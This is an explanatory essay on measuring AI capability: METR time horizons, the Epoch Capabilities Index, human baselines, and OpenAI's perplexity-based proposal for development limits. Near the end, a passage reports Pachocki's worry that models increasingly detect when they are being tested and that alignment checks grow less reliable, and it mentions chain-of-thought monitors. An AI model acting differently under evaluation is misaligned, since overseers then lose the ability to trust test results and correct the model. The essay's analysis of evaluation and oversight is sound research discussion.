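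This probably exaggerated progress in 2024. The horizon rose from about 5 minutes with GPT-4o in May 2024 to about an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and much of that rise was across the flat stretch. The flat stretch can't explain the growth since then, which was all above it. Over the next nine months, the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5, doubling every 3.7 months.

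Human time does have equal steps as a measure of labour cost, since eight hours of an engineer's work cost about twice as much as four, however hard the work is for an AI. The time horizon is therefore easier to defend as a measure of how much labour an AI can replace in a single task than as a measure of intelligence.

Errors in the human times could also distort the time horizons. METR averages only successful attempts. If five people try a task, three finish in 4 hours and two give up after 10, METR records 4 hours, although a typical contractor would need longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically off by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour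 horizon would become 5 or 28 hours.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. Under the formula, if all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon is too, so the doubling time stays the same. The trend would change only if the error differed between short and long tasks. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. The human times for the longest tasks would then be too short, and METR would be underestimating the growth.

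### Running out of long tasks

The method became much less precise in early 2026, when models started to complete most of METR's tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than 12 times the lower bound. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the leading models would take about 13 months to improve by that factor, so METR could not distinguish Opus 4.6 from a model a year more advanced.

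Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally but still thought the result was important. In January 2026, Cotra had forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Opus 4.6 had already reached half the central estimate in February, and the working week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra would be at the top of the range.

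In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR described even the expanded collection of tasks as nearly saturated. In April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's graph might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the graph and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

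A precise estimate of the horizon depends on having tasks on both sides of the 50% point. When a model succeeds on almost everything up to 8 hours, the estimate depends on a few very long tasks, and one lucky success or faulty scoring program can change it a lot. The upper limit is the least precise, because successes on shorter tasks show only that the horizon is at least several hours, and ruling out a horizon of several days takes repeated failures on very long tasks.

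The human times for those tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and used estimates for the rest. If an expert estimates 20 hours for a task that would really take 50, the error affects the measured horizon of any model that completes it.

Collecting better human times would be expensive. Suppose METR wanted three successful attempts at each task in a set of 30, with each attempt taking 40 hours at $100 an hour. That would take 3,600 hours of skilled work, or about two years for one person, and cost $360,000. If half the attempts failed after taking just as long, both figures would double. If the horizon rose tenfold over the following year, METR would need 400-hour tasks. Each attempt would then take ten working weeks, and 30 tasks would cost $3.6 million even if nobody failed. At that rate of growth, the leading models' horizon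 would also go through most of another doubling during those ten weeks.

Estimates are cheaper, and at least some of the longest November tasks use them. METR also uses other evidence. In September 2026, it assessed whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research, relying primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on trends in earlier models. It also ran a few tests of its own. In one, the model had to do open-ended research and write a report.

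### Tasks that need judgement

Long tasks with a checkable answer cover only part of what a researcher does. A program can test whether code runs twice as fast, but it can't easily determine whether an experiment was worth doing. The November update therefore includes work that depends on judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

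Published accounts of the first task differ. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings are compatible if the bar was lower than what METR would put to use, but together they are hard to reconcile with Faisal's statement that no model cleared the bar on work that needed judgement. The safest reading is that models have improved at designing evaluations but still don't do it well enough to replace METR's researchers.

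Trends are also much harder to establish on these tasks. The score depends on the opinions of a few experts, who may become stricter or more lenient over time, and "borderline" has no obvious equivalent in hours. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations but said much more work was needed.

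### From test tasks to ordinary work

Critics have questioned how far time horizons apply to work outside the test, and METR accepts much of this criticism. The most common complaint is that nearly all the tasks involve software. METR replies that its follow-up research found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons themselves differed. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, which could mean minutes in one field and weeks in another. The claim that "AI has a 12-hour time horizon" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of work.

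Automatic scoring also makes the tasks easier than real ones. A program might pass every test and still be too badly organised for any company to want to maintain. METR found that AI performance "drops substantially" when the whole piece of work is judged, not just whether it passes automatic checks. Its original research also found that agents did worse on messier tasks. The horizons on its graph apply to unusually tidy work, and would be shorter if a demanding reviewer scored the results.

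AI companies may also be training their models on this kind of problem. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted these fields, and reinforcement learning works well there because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that other abilities may not have accelerated as much. METR keeps some of its tasks private, which helps to stop models from memorising the answers but doesn't stop companies from training on similar tasks. Its judgement tasks are a better response because they test abilities that are harder to train in this way. The weaker results on those tasks suggest that the objection is partly right.

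The contractors who set the human times are also at a disadvantage to ordinary employees because they have never seen the project before. An engineer who maintains a payments program might fix a fault in 20 minutes that would take a newcomer 2 hours. METR agrees that this probably makes its times too long, and it compares its 2-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in 2 hours. The comparison is fair to the AI, which also starts without background knowledge of the project, but an employer who reads "2 hours" as 2 hours of an experienced employee's time will expect too much.

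Records from inside AI companies give some idea of the combined size of these effects. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data that OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI with estimates on METR's scale. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times longer at Google. Naam's figures imply that the best systems could reliably handle research tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizon at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the METR graph would predict.

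Naam's comparison also has a weakness. Its estimates on METR's scale were extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, rather than measured by running METR's tasks. Some of the 33-fold difference may therefore come from the conversion.

The choice of 80% also makes the difference look larger. In real work, some tasks fail for reasons that have nothing to do with their length, such as a missing password or a request that makes no sense. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible for the model with the 2-hour horizon described earlier. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, it has to complete 94% of the possible ones, so its 80% horizon falls from 24 minutes to about 5, while its 50% horizon falls only from 120 minutes to 79. Naam's figures are good evidence that AI is much less reliable in a company than on a tidy test, but they don't show that METR's 50% horizons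 are 33 times too long.

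## Can general ability be reduced to one number?

A time horizon mostly describes software work, but employers and governments often want to know how capable a system is in general. Researchers have tried two ways of expressing general ability as a single number. Some list the abilities that make up human intelligence and check how many of them a system has. Others look for one hidden quantity that would explain the test scores of hundreds of models.

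A single number is convenient because anyone can plot it over time or write it into a rule. Someone has to choose how much each skill counts towards it, however, and the number alone doesn't show that choice.

### Scales based on human ability

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), most of them at Google DeepMind, classify systems by how well they perform compared with skilled adults, and by whether they do so on one task or on many. "Skilled" means that a test of English writing compares the system only with people who are literate and fluent in English. For general systems, the levels are:

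| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks | Examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | None |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | None |

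Narrow systems had already got much further. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was at Level 5 for its one task.

To work out a general system's level, a tester would choose a wide range of tasks, measure how well skilled adults do on each, and find the level the system reaches on most of them. Morris and colleagues did not supply the tasks, so the result depends on which ones the tester chooses. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% of wins and ties on GDPval would suggest at least Level 2, but the much newer Claude Fable 5.2's 41% on the Remote Labor Index is too low to count as "most".

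*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does specify tests. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10% of the system's total AGI score.

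GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics, reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. These scores date from October 2025, and several generations of models have appeared since.

The equal weights are a convention. If storing memories counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 51%. If storing memories counted for nothing, the score would rise to 63%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can be misleading, since a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do.

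Both scales also have an upper limit. No ability can earn more than its 10%, so a model that proves new theorems gets the same ten points for mathematics as GPT-5. A government could use such a score to judge how close a system is to human breadth, but not to track how far it exceeds people in a dangerous field.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a profile of separate abilities instead of a single total, so that a system's weaknesses stay visible. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). Testers would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults, then show where each system falls within the human range on each faculty.

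### Inferring ability from many tests

Schools have a similar measurement problem when two pupils sit different exams, because 60% on a hard paper may be a better result than 80% on an easy one. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, solves it by estimating the difficulty of the exams and the ability of the pupils together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to AI, with models as the pupils and whole benchmarks as the exams. Their work is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses this equation:

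**Expected score = σ(α(C − D))**

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its steepness. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons. With α = 1, a model should score 50% if its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty (*C* − *D* = 0), 73% if its ability is one unit higher, and 88% if it is two units higher.

The steepness describes how quickly scores rise around the midpoint. Epoch AI compares two equally difficult benchmarks: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 index points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark is better at separating models close to its difficulty but worse at separating models far above or below it, since those all score near 100% or 0%.

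An invented example shows how the method compares models that have never taken the same test. Suppose that α is 1 for both an easy and a hard benchmark:

1. Model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark and model B scores 88%, so B is two units above A.
2. B scores 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is one unit above B.
3. Model C scores 73% on the hard benchmark, so C is one unit above its difficulty and four units above A.

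The equation also predicts that C would score 98% on the easy benchmark, which someone could check. Real data are noisier, so a computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

Only differences in ability affect the predictions, so the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old common-sense benchmark. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model with 150 points is therefore not 15% more able than one with 130, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

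By mid-2026, Epoch AI was combining 41 benchmarks. It has also switched to a statistical method that produces a range of plausible scores for each model. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The ranges are fairly wide. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5 points and a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7 and Claude Opus 5 had 161.6, so the order of the top three was uncertain. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out later and have since taken the lead.

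*C*, which Epoch AI calls a capability, summarizes measured performance. Many of the scores come from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models. If testers under-elicited a model on every benchmark, its index score would also be too low, and averaging over 41 benchmarks would not correct the error.

METR's formula for the time horizon is a version of the same equation, with the logarithm of the horizon as the ability and the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty. But METR measures or estimates difficulty by timing people, whereas Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores. Inferring difficulty makes the ECI much easier to extend, because a new benchmark needs no human participants, but ECI units have no meaning outside the tests.

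### How much the number predicts

A single number can summarise ability well only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, which is largely true of current models. The equation of Ho and colleagues explained 81% of the variation in results on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

The index also predicts results on tests outside it. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models in METR's data to relate index scores to time horizons, then tested the relationship on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the public index launched. At the recent growth of 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, not far from the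 3.6 months reported for METR's latest tasks.

The ECI's broad ranking of models seems to depend little on which benchmarks Epoch AI included. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the ECI with an index built from a different set of benchmarks. Across 118 model versions, the correlation was 0.95 between the two indexes and 0.97 between their rankings. This doesn't prove that either index measures general ability, because both could leave out the same things, such as working with other people or learning over several months.

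Differences between developers remain. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, and worse on GeoBench, a test of identifying places from images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Someone choosing a model for programming would therefore do better to use a programming benchmark, or the software index that Epoch AI publishes alongside its mathematics and cybersecurity indices.

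Another technical weakness is that the method treats each benchmark as one result, however many questions it contains. If a benchmark's makers published it as two equally difficult halves, its questions would count twice as much, even though the models hadn't changed. Developers can also train for popular benchmarks, which would inflate their models' index scores. Epoch AI reports some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, so the index may understate how far those models are behind the best closed ones.

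### Has progress sped up since 2024?

Ho and colleagues found that growth in the best score at each date sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Using the rescaled index and data to December 2025, Epoch AI reported a similar speed-up of 90%. It also reported that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40%, beginning in October 2024.

The later data show a larger change. Epoch AI separates reasoning models, which produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, from earlier kinds. The best scores rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 points a year among the others. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their trend line was already about 5 points above the line for the other models, which is roughly nine months of progress at the slower rate.

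Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data. When progress never sped up, the method still falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. When progress doubled in speed, it usually detected the change within two or three months. The method could therefore be a useful early warning, but a government would need other evidence before acting on it.

The other evidence is mixed. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of growth curve on four measures and found that progress had accelerated on three. On those three, separate straight lines for reasoning and other models fitted best, but several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, possibly because it allows only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not been training their models for those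 conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, which makes acceleration hard to detect.

Anthropic's internal version of the index may show a second, more recent acceleration. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes about the organisation, describes this version as covering about 300 models, mostly from the public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the public and internal parts, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

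When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its estimate of how much progress had sped up depended heavily on where it placed the bend in the trend line. The estimate was 1.86 times the earlier pace with the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times with the bend at Opus 4.6, which came out ten weeks later. One unusually strong model has a large effect on a trend that covers only a few months.

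By November there were more models to compare. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain, but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily check this judgement because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

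The public index can roughly confirm or contradict the speed-up, but it can't identify the cause. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic's scores rose by 14 points a year. Between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, they rose by 23 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. If the second period ends instead with Opus 5, released six weeks after Fable 5, the rate falls to about 17.5 points a year, or 1.25 times the earlier rate.

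These scores support some acceleration at Anthropic, but not yet across the industry. Fable 5 was almost exactly on Epoch AI's overall trend line, and no model in the next two months of data scored higher. Part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up, since Opus 4.5 was about 3 points behind Gemini 3 Pro at release. Models released since mid-August could change this conclusion. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 168.8 points in early December 2026, with a 90% interval from 165.2 to 175.0, so a leading score well above 175 by then would be good evidence of a wider acceleration.

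In November, Kinniment and colleagues introduced METR's own index, the MCI, alongside the new time horizons. Their update is about abilities relevant to AI research, so the MCI has a narrower purpose than the ECI. Combining tests is a sensible response to METR's shortage of long tasks, because the index can include tasks that nobody has timed people on.

### Are the steps on the scale equal?

These claims about acceleration, like the trend in time horizons, depend on the scale having equal steps. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear in this sense, so a rise from 100 to 110 is "in theory" as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

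A point does have a fixed meaning in terms of test scores. Rearranging the equation gives:

**score / (1 − score) = e^(α(C − D))**

The left-hand side is the odds of success. With α = 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by *e*, or about 2.72, wherever the model started. This is why the scores in the earlier example were 50%, 73% and 88%, which correspond to odds of 1, 2.72 and 7.39. But two changes that multiply the odds on a test by the same amount need not be equal steps in ability. For a bridge designer, going from 88% to 95% reliability may be worth far more than going from 50% to 73%, though both are rises of about one unit.

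The test results can't settle which scale is right, because a different scale can fit them equally well. Suppose that we define a new ability score A = e^C and a new difficulty B = e^D. The equation becomes:

**Expected score = A^α / (A^α + B^α)**

This gives exactly the same prediction for every model on every benchmark, but it turns linear growth into exponential growth. A model that gains one unit a year on the old scale multiplies its ability by 2.72 each year on the new one. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained 0.55 units a year. That is a 1.7-fold annual increase on the new scale, or a 7.6-fold annual increase when converted to a time horizon using their formula.

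A change of scale could also remove the apparent acceleration in 2024. If each point above 135 represented less than half as much ability as a point below it, the rise from 6 to 14 points a year would not be an acceleration in ability. There is no particular reason to believe this, but there is also no independent measure of ability to rule it out. Such distortions do occur. Fithian found a stretch of METR's scale where much longer tasks were barely harder for AI. One way to check would be to look at developers who reached 135 later. If the scale were distorted, they too would seem to speed up as they passed that score, whatever the date.

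The choice of benchmarks is a separate problem. Researchers design new benchmarks to be difficult but not impossible for current models, and stop using old ones that every model passes. The benchmarks in use therefore depend partly on what current models can do. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, the skills that recent training has improved most.

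A changing mix of tests could make steady progress look like acceleration. As a simplified example, suppose that models gain a constant 10 points a year in reasoning and 4 points a year in everything else. If reasoning makes up 30% of the tests, the overall score rises by 5.8 points a year. If new benchmarks increase its share to 70%, the score rises by 8.2 points a year, and progress appears to have sped up by 41%. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML fits this explanation, but it also fits the one about attempts and tools.

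A defender of the index can reply that it is useful even without equal steps, as long as it puts models in roughly the right order and predicts how they will do on tests they haven't taken. Changing the scale affects neither, since both versions of the equation give the same ranking and predicted scores.

This reply seems right, and it suggests that a government could use such an index to set a rule for every model above a stated score, since that would need only a reliable ranking. If a rule were instead triggered by progress becoming twice as fast, each point on the index would have to represent the same increase in ability, so whether the rule was triggered could depend on a statistical convention.

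Even the first kind of rule would need precautions, because a model's score can change after its release. Using data to December 2025, Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 points and GPT-5.2 at 152.0. By September 2026, new results and the change of method had moved them to 153.1 and 153.3, putting GPT-5.2 ahead. A threshold of 153.5 would have applied to Gemini 3 Pro in December but not in September. A law could avoid this by fixing the benchmarks and method in advance, but those benchmarks would eventually become too easy to separate the best models.

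### Where do people fall on the scale?

A scale based on human ability includes human reference points. Level 2 represents the median skilled adult, and an AGI score of 100% represents a well-educated adult. The ECI includes only models, so its scores alone can't show whether 162 points is above or below human level.

Researchers can add people by treating each group as if it were another model and entering its test scores. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* did this with published human baselines. On its version of the original scale, the groups came out as follows:

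| Group | Score | Nearest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | Far below Claude 3 Opus |
| Educated person from another field | 1.54 | Just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Expert in the field | 2.54 | Equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 | Slightly above GPT-5 (2.81) |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Far above GPT-5 |

Newer models have since scored higher. On Epoch AI's scale, Fable 5 leads GPT-5 by about half as much as GPT-5 leads Claude 3 Opus. If the same proportion held on the scale that includes humans, Fable 5 would be above the committee of experts but still well below the top performer. The Lab expected the best models to match the top performer around October 2027.

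The human scores are much less certain than the table suggests, because most groups have only two to four results each. The top performer combines a leading GeoBench player with a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, each of whom scored 90% on a single test. One of the committee's two results comes from teams that had four and a half hours for research-level mathematics problems. The other is how often finance experts agreed with each other, which isn't a test score in the usual sense. The Lab's forecast ranges from May 2027 to March 2028, excluding any uncertainty about where the top performer belongs.

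The Lab also had to remove 8 of the 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI and several tests of common sense, to get a sensible order. With all 38, the average person ranked above the experts. Experts had mostly taken tests that are hard for everyone, while average people had mostly taken tests that are easy for people but were hard for AI. Because the models failed those tests, the method rated them as difficult and gave people a lot of credit for passing them.

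Missing data explain part of this. When the Lab assumed that experts would get full marks on any test where average people scored above 90%, most expert groups moved back above the average person. The average person's score was still too high, and the Lab suspects this is also due to missing data, because average people had not taken the hard tests.

More data would probably fix the order of the human groups, but not the comparison with AI. The equation gives each benchmark a single difficulty for everyone who takes it, but the results of Humanity's First Exam showed that different things are difficult for people and for models. Removing the tests that people find easy makes the scale more consistent, but leaves out many of the things that people still do better than models. "Expert level" on the Lab's scale therefore means expert level on technical questions with definite answers.

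An index with several dimensions could place a model above experts in scientific knowledge and below them in solving unfamiliar visual puzzles. It would need many more results, because every group of people would have to take every kind of test, so experts would have to take easy tests and ordinary people hard ones. Anyone who wanted one threshold for general ability would also have to decide how much each dimension should count.

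## Can prediction loss measure intelligence without any task?

Human baselines, time horizons and combined indices all depend on which tasks the testers choose and how well they set up the model. Prediction loss measures how badly a language model predicts text it has never seen. It requires no tasks, and a developer can calculate it as soon as pretraining ends. AI companies rarely publish their loss figures, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed using such figures to help set limits on AI development.

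### How to calculate it

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers look up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next and take the negative natural logarithm. The average over a whole text is the log-perplexity, also called the cross-entropy loss:

**L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n**

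Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that a model has read "I" and gives the next three words these invented probabilities:

| Next token | Probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| really | 1/8 | 2.08 |
| like | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 1/4 | 1.39 |

The log-perplexity is the average of the last column, 1.39. The perplexity is e^1.39, or about 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of zero.

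Predicting "chocolate" takes little intelligence, but some tokens are much harder. A model can better predict the last line of a proof if it can follow the proof, and the next line of a program if it understands what the program is for. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a computer can use very short codes for the tokens it predicts are likely and longer codes for unlikely ones. Pachocki argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training such a compressor on a huge amount of text, and that other methods mostly make use of that intelligence.

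### Why test a model before post-training?

Measuring loss avoids much of the elicitation problem. Nobody has to find the right prompt or build a scaffold, and a base model has not yet learned to refuse dangerous questions. Two engineers who run the same base model on the same text should get the same loss.

Loss is also easier to forecast than test scores. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2024) explain that loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, while a multiple-choice score also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability over a few wrong answers, which is harder to predict. Forecasting loss could give a government early warning of roughly how strong a model was, before the developer finished building a product around it.

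But loss avoids the elicitation problem partly because it measures only how well a model predicts text, while a regulator wants to know whether the model can break into a power company. To relate loss to that ability, someone has to post-train a model with a known loss, give it tools and test what it can do. If they do this badly, they will underestimate how dangerous models with that loss can be. Better post-training next year could also make systems built from the same base model more dangerous, even though the base model's loss stays the same.

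### OpenAI's figures and the proposed limits

OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). For models from GPT-3.5 onwards, it uses internal code that it keeps out of their training data. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, a Chinese news report, summarises the abilities that Pachocki links to each level. The middle column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token:

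| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Associated abilities |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solving long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (forecast) | 50–51% | Unknown |

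The improvement from 37% to 47% applies to every token, so it accumulates over a long text, even though it sounds small for the difference between holding a conversation and solving open problems. Compressing 1,000 tokens of code with the 0.76 model would take 23% less storage than with GPT-3.5. Most tokens in a program are easy to predict, and GPT-3.5 probably got those right, so much of the improvement may come from the few that require real understanding.

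Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He warns that developers may not be testing for them today. The essay also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable, and models to detect more often when they are being tested. AI has started to contribute ideas for pretraining, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

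Pachocki therefore proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, after which they could move on to a second limit. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage, which gives the example of a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is planning something harmful. Altman and Brockman used the same measurements in OpenAI's wider proposal a week later.

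The essay does not specify the first limit or who would decide whether developers had met the milestone. According to Davidmanheim, several OpenAI employees responded to early criticism by saying the essay was not yet a specific proposal.

### What happened in early 2026?

In OpenAI's data, loss has fallen much faster since the start of 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note published by METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the calculation.

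A company would get from 0.76 to the window of 0.68 to 0.70 in five or six months at the newer rate, or in about three years at the older one. A government's preparations depend heavily on which rate continues, but the newer rate is based on less than a year of data and only a few models.

The factor of seven is also due in large part to how slowly loss fell in the earlier period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to Pachocki's essay, loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76, about 0.04 a year. That is roughly twice the older rate and a quarter of the newer one.

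gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that requires no speed-up in research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, in a model with the codename Spud, around March 2026. A larger training run or two could account for the rest, since outsiders estimate that the biggest runs take three to four months and GPT-6.2 Astra probably followed five or six months after Spud. gw does not claim that this is definitely true, but criticises METR's note for leaving it out.

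If gw is right, much of the fall is a one-off, and progress should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog. If AI itself is improving the pretraining methods, the fall could continue or get steeper. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation. That would help distinguish better methods, which lower the loss for the same amount of computation, from the effect of using more computation. The plot would still not show whether people or AI had found the better methods.

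The measurement could also be flawed. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has little held-out data. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely. Another objection is that recent models train on more code, so they could have become better at predicting code without becoming equally better at everything else.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

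Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. However, loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit: it leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning, developers can manipulate it, and a cap on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

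oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists the examples that Kaplan gives for the first drawback. The index is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
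| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Epoch AI found that leading reasoning models gained 14 points a year, so this gap equals about 19 months of progress. A limit of 0.90 would have allowed both models but prohibited GPT-4.5, even though it scored 12 points below o3.

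The same figures also give some support to Pachocki's view. Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and scored 10 points higher. Among models with similar post-training, lower loss may well mean greater ability, although a single pair is weak evidence. Pachocki also concedes the main point in the essay, noting that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

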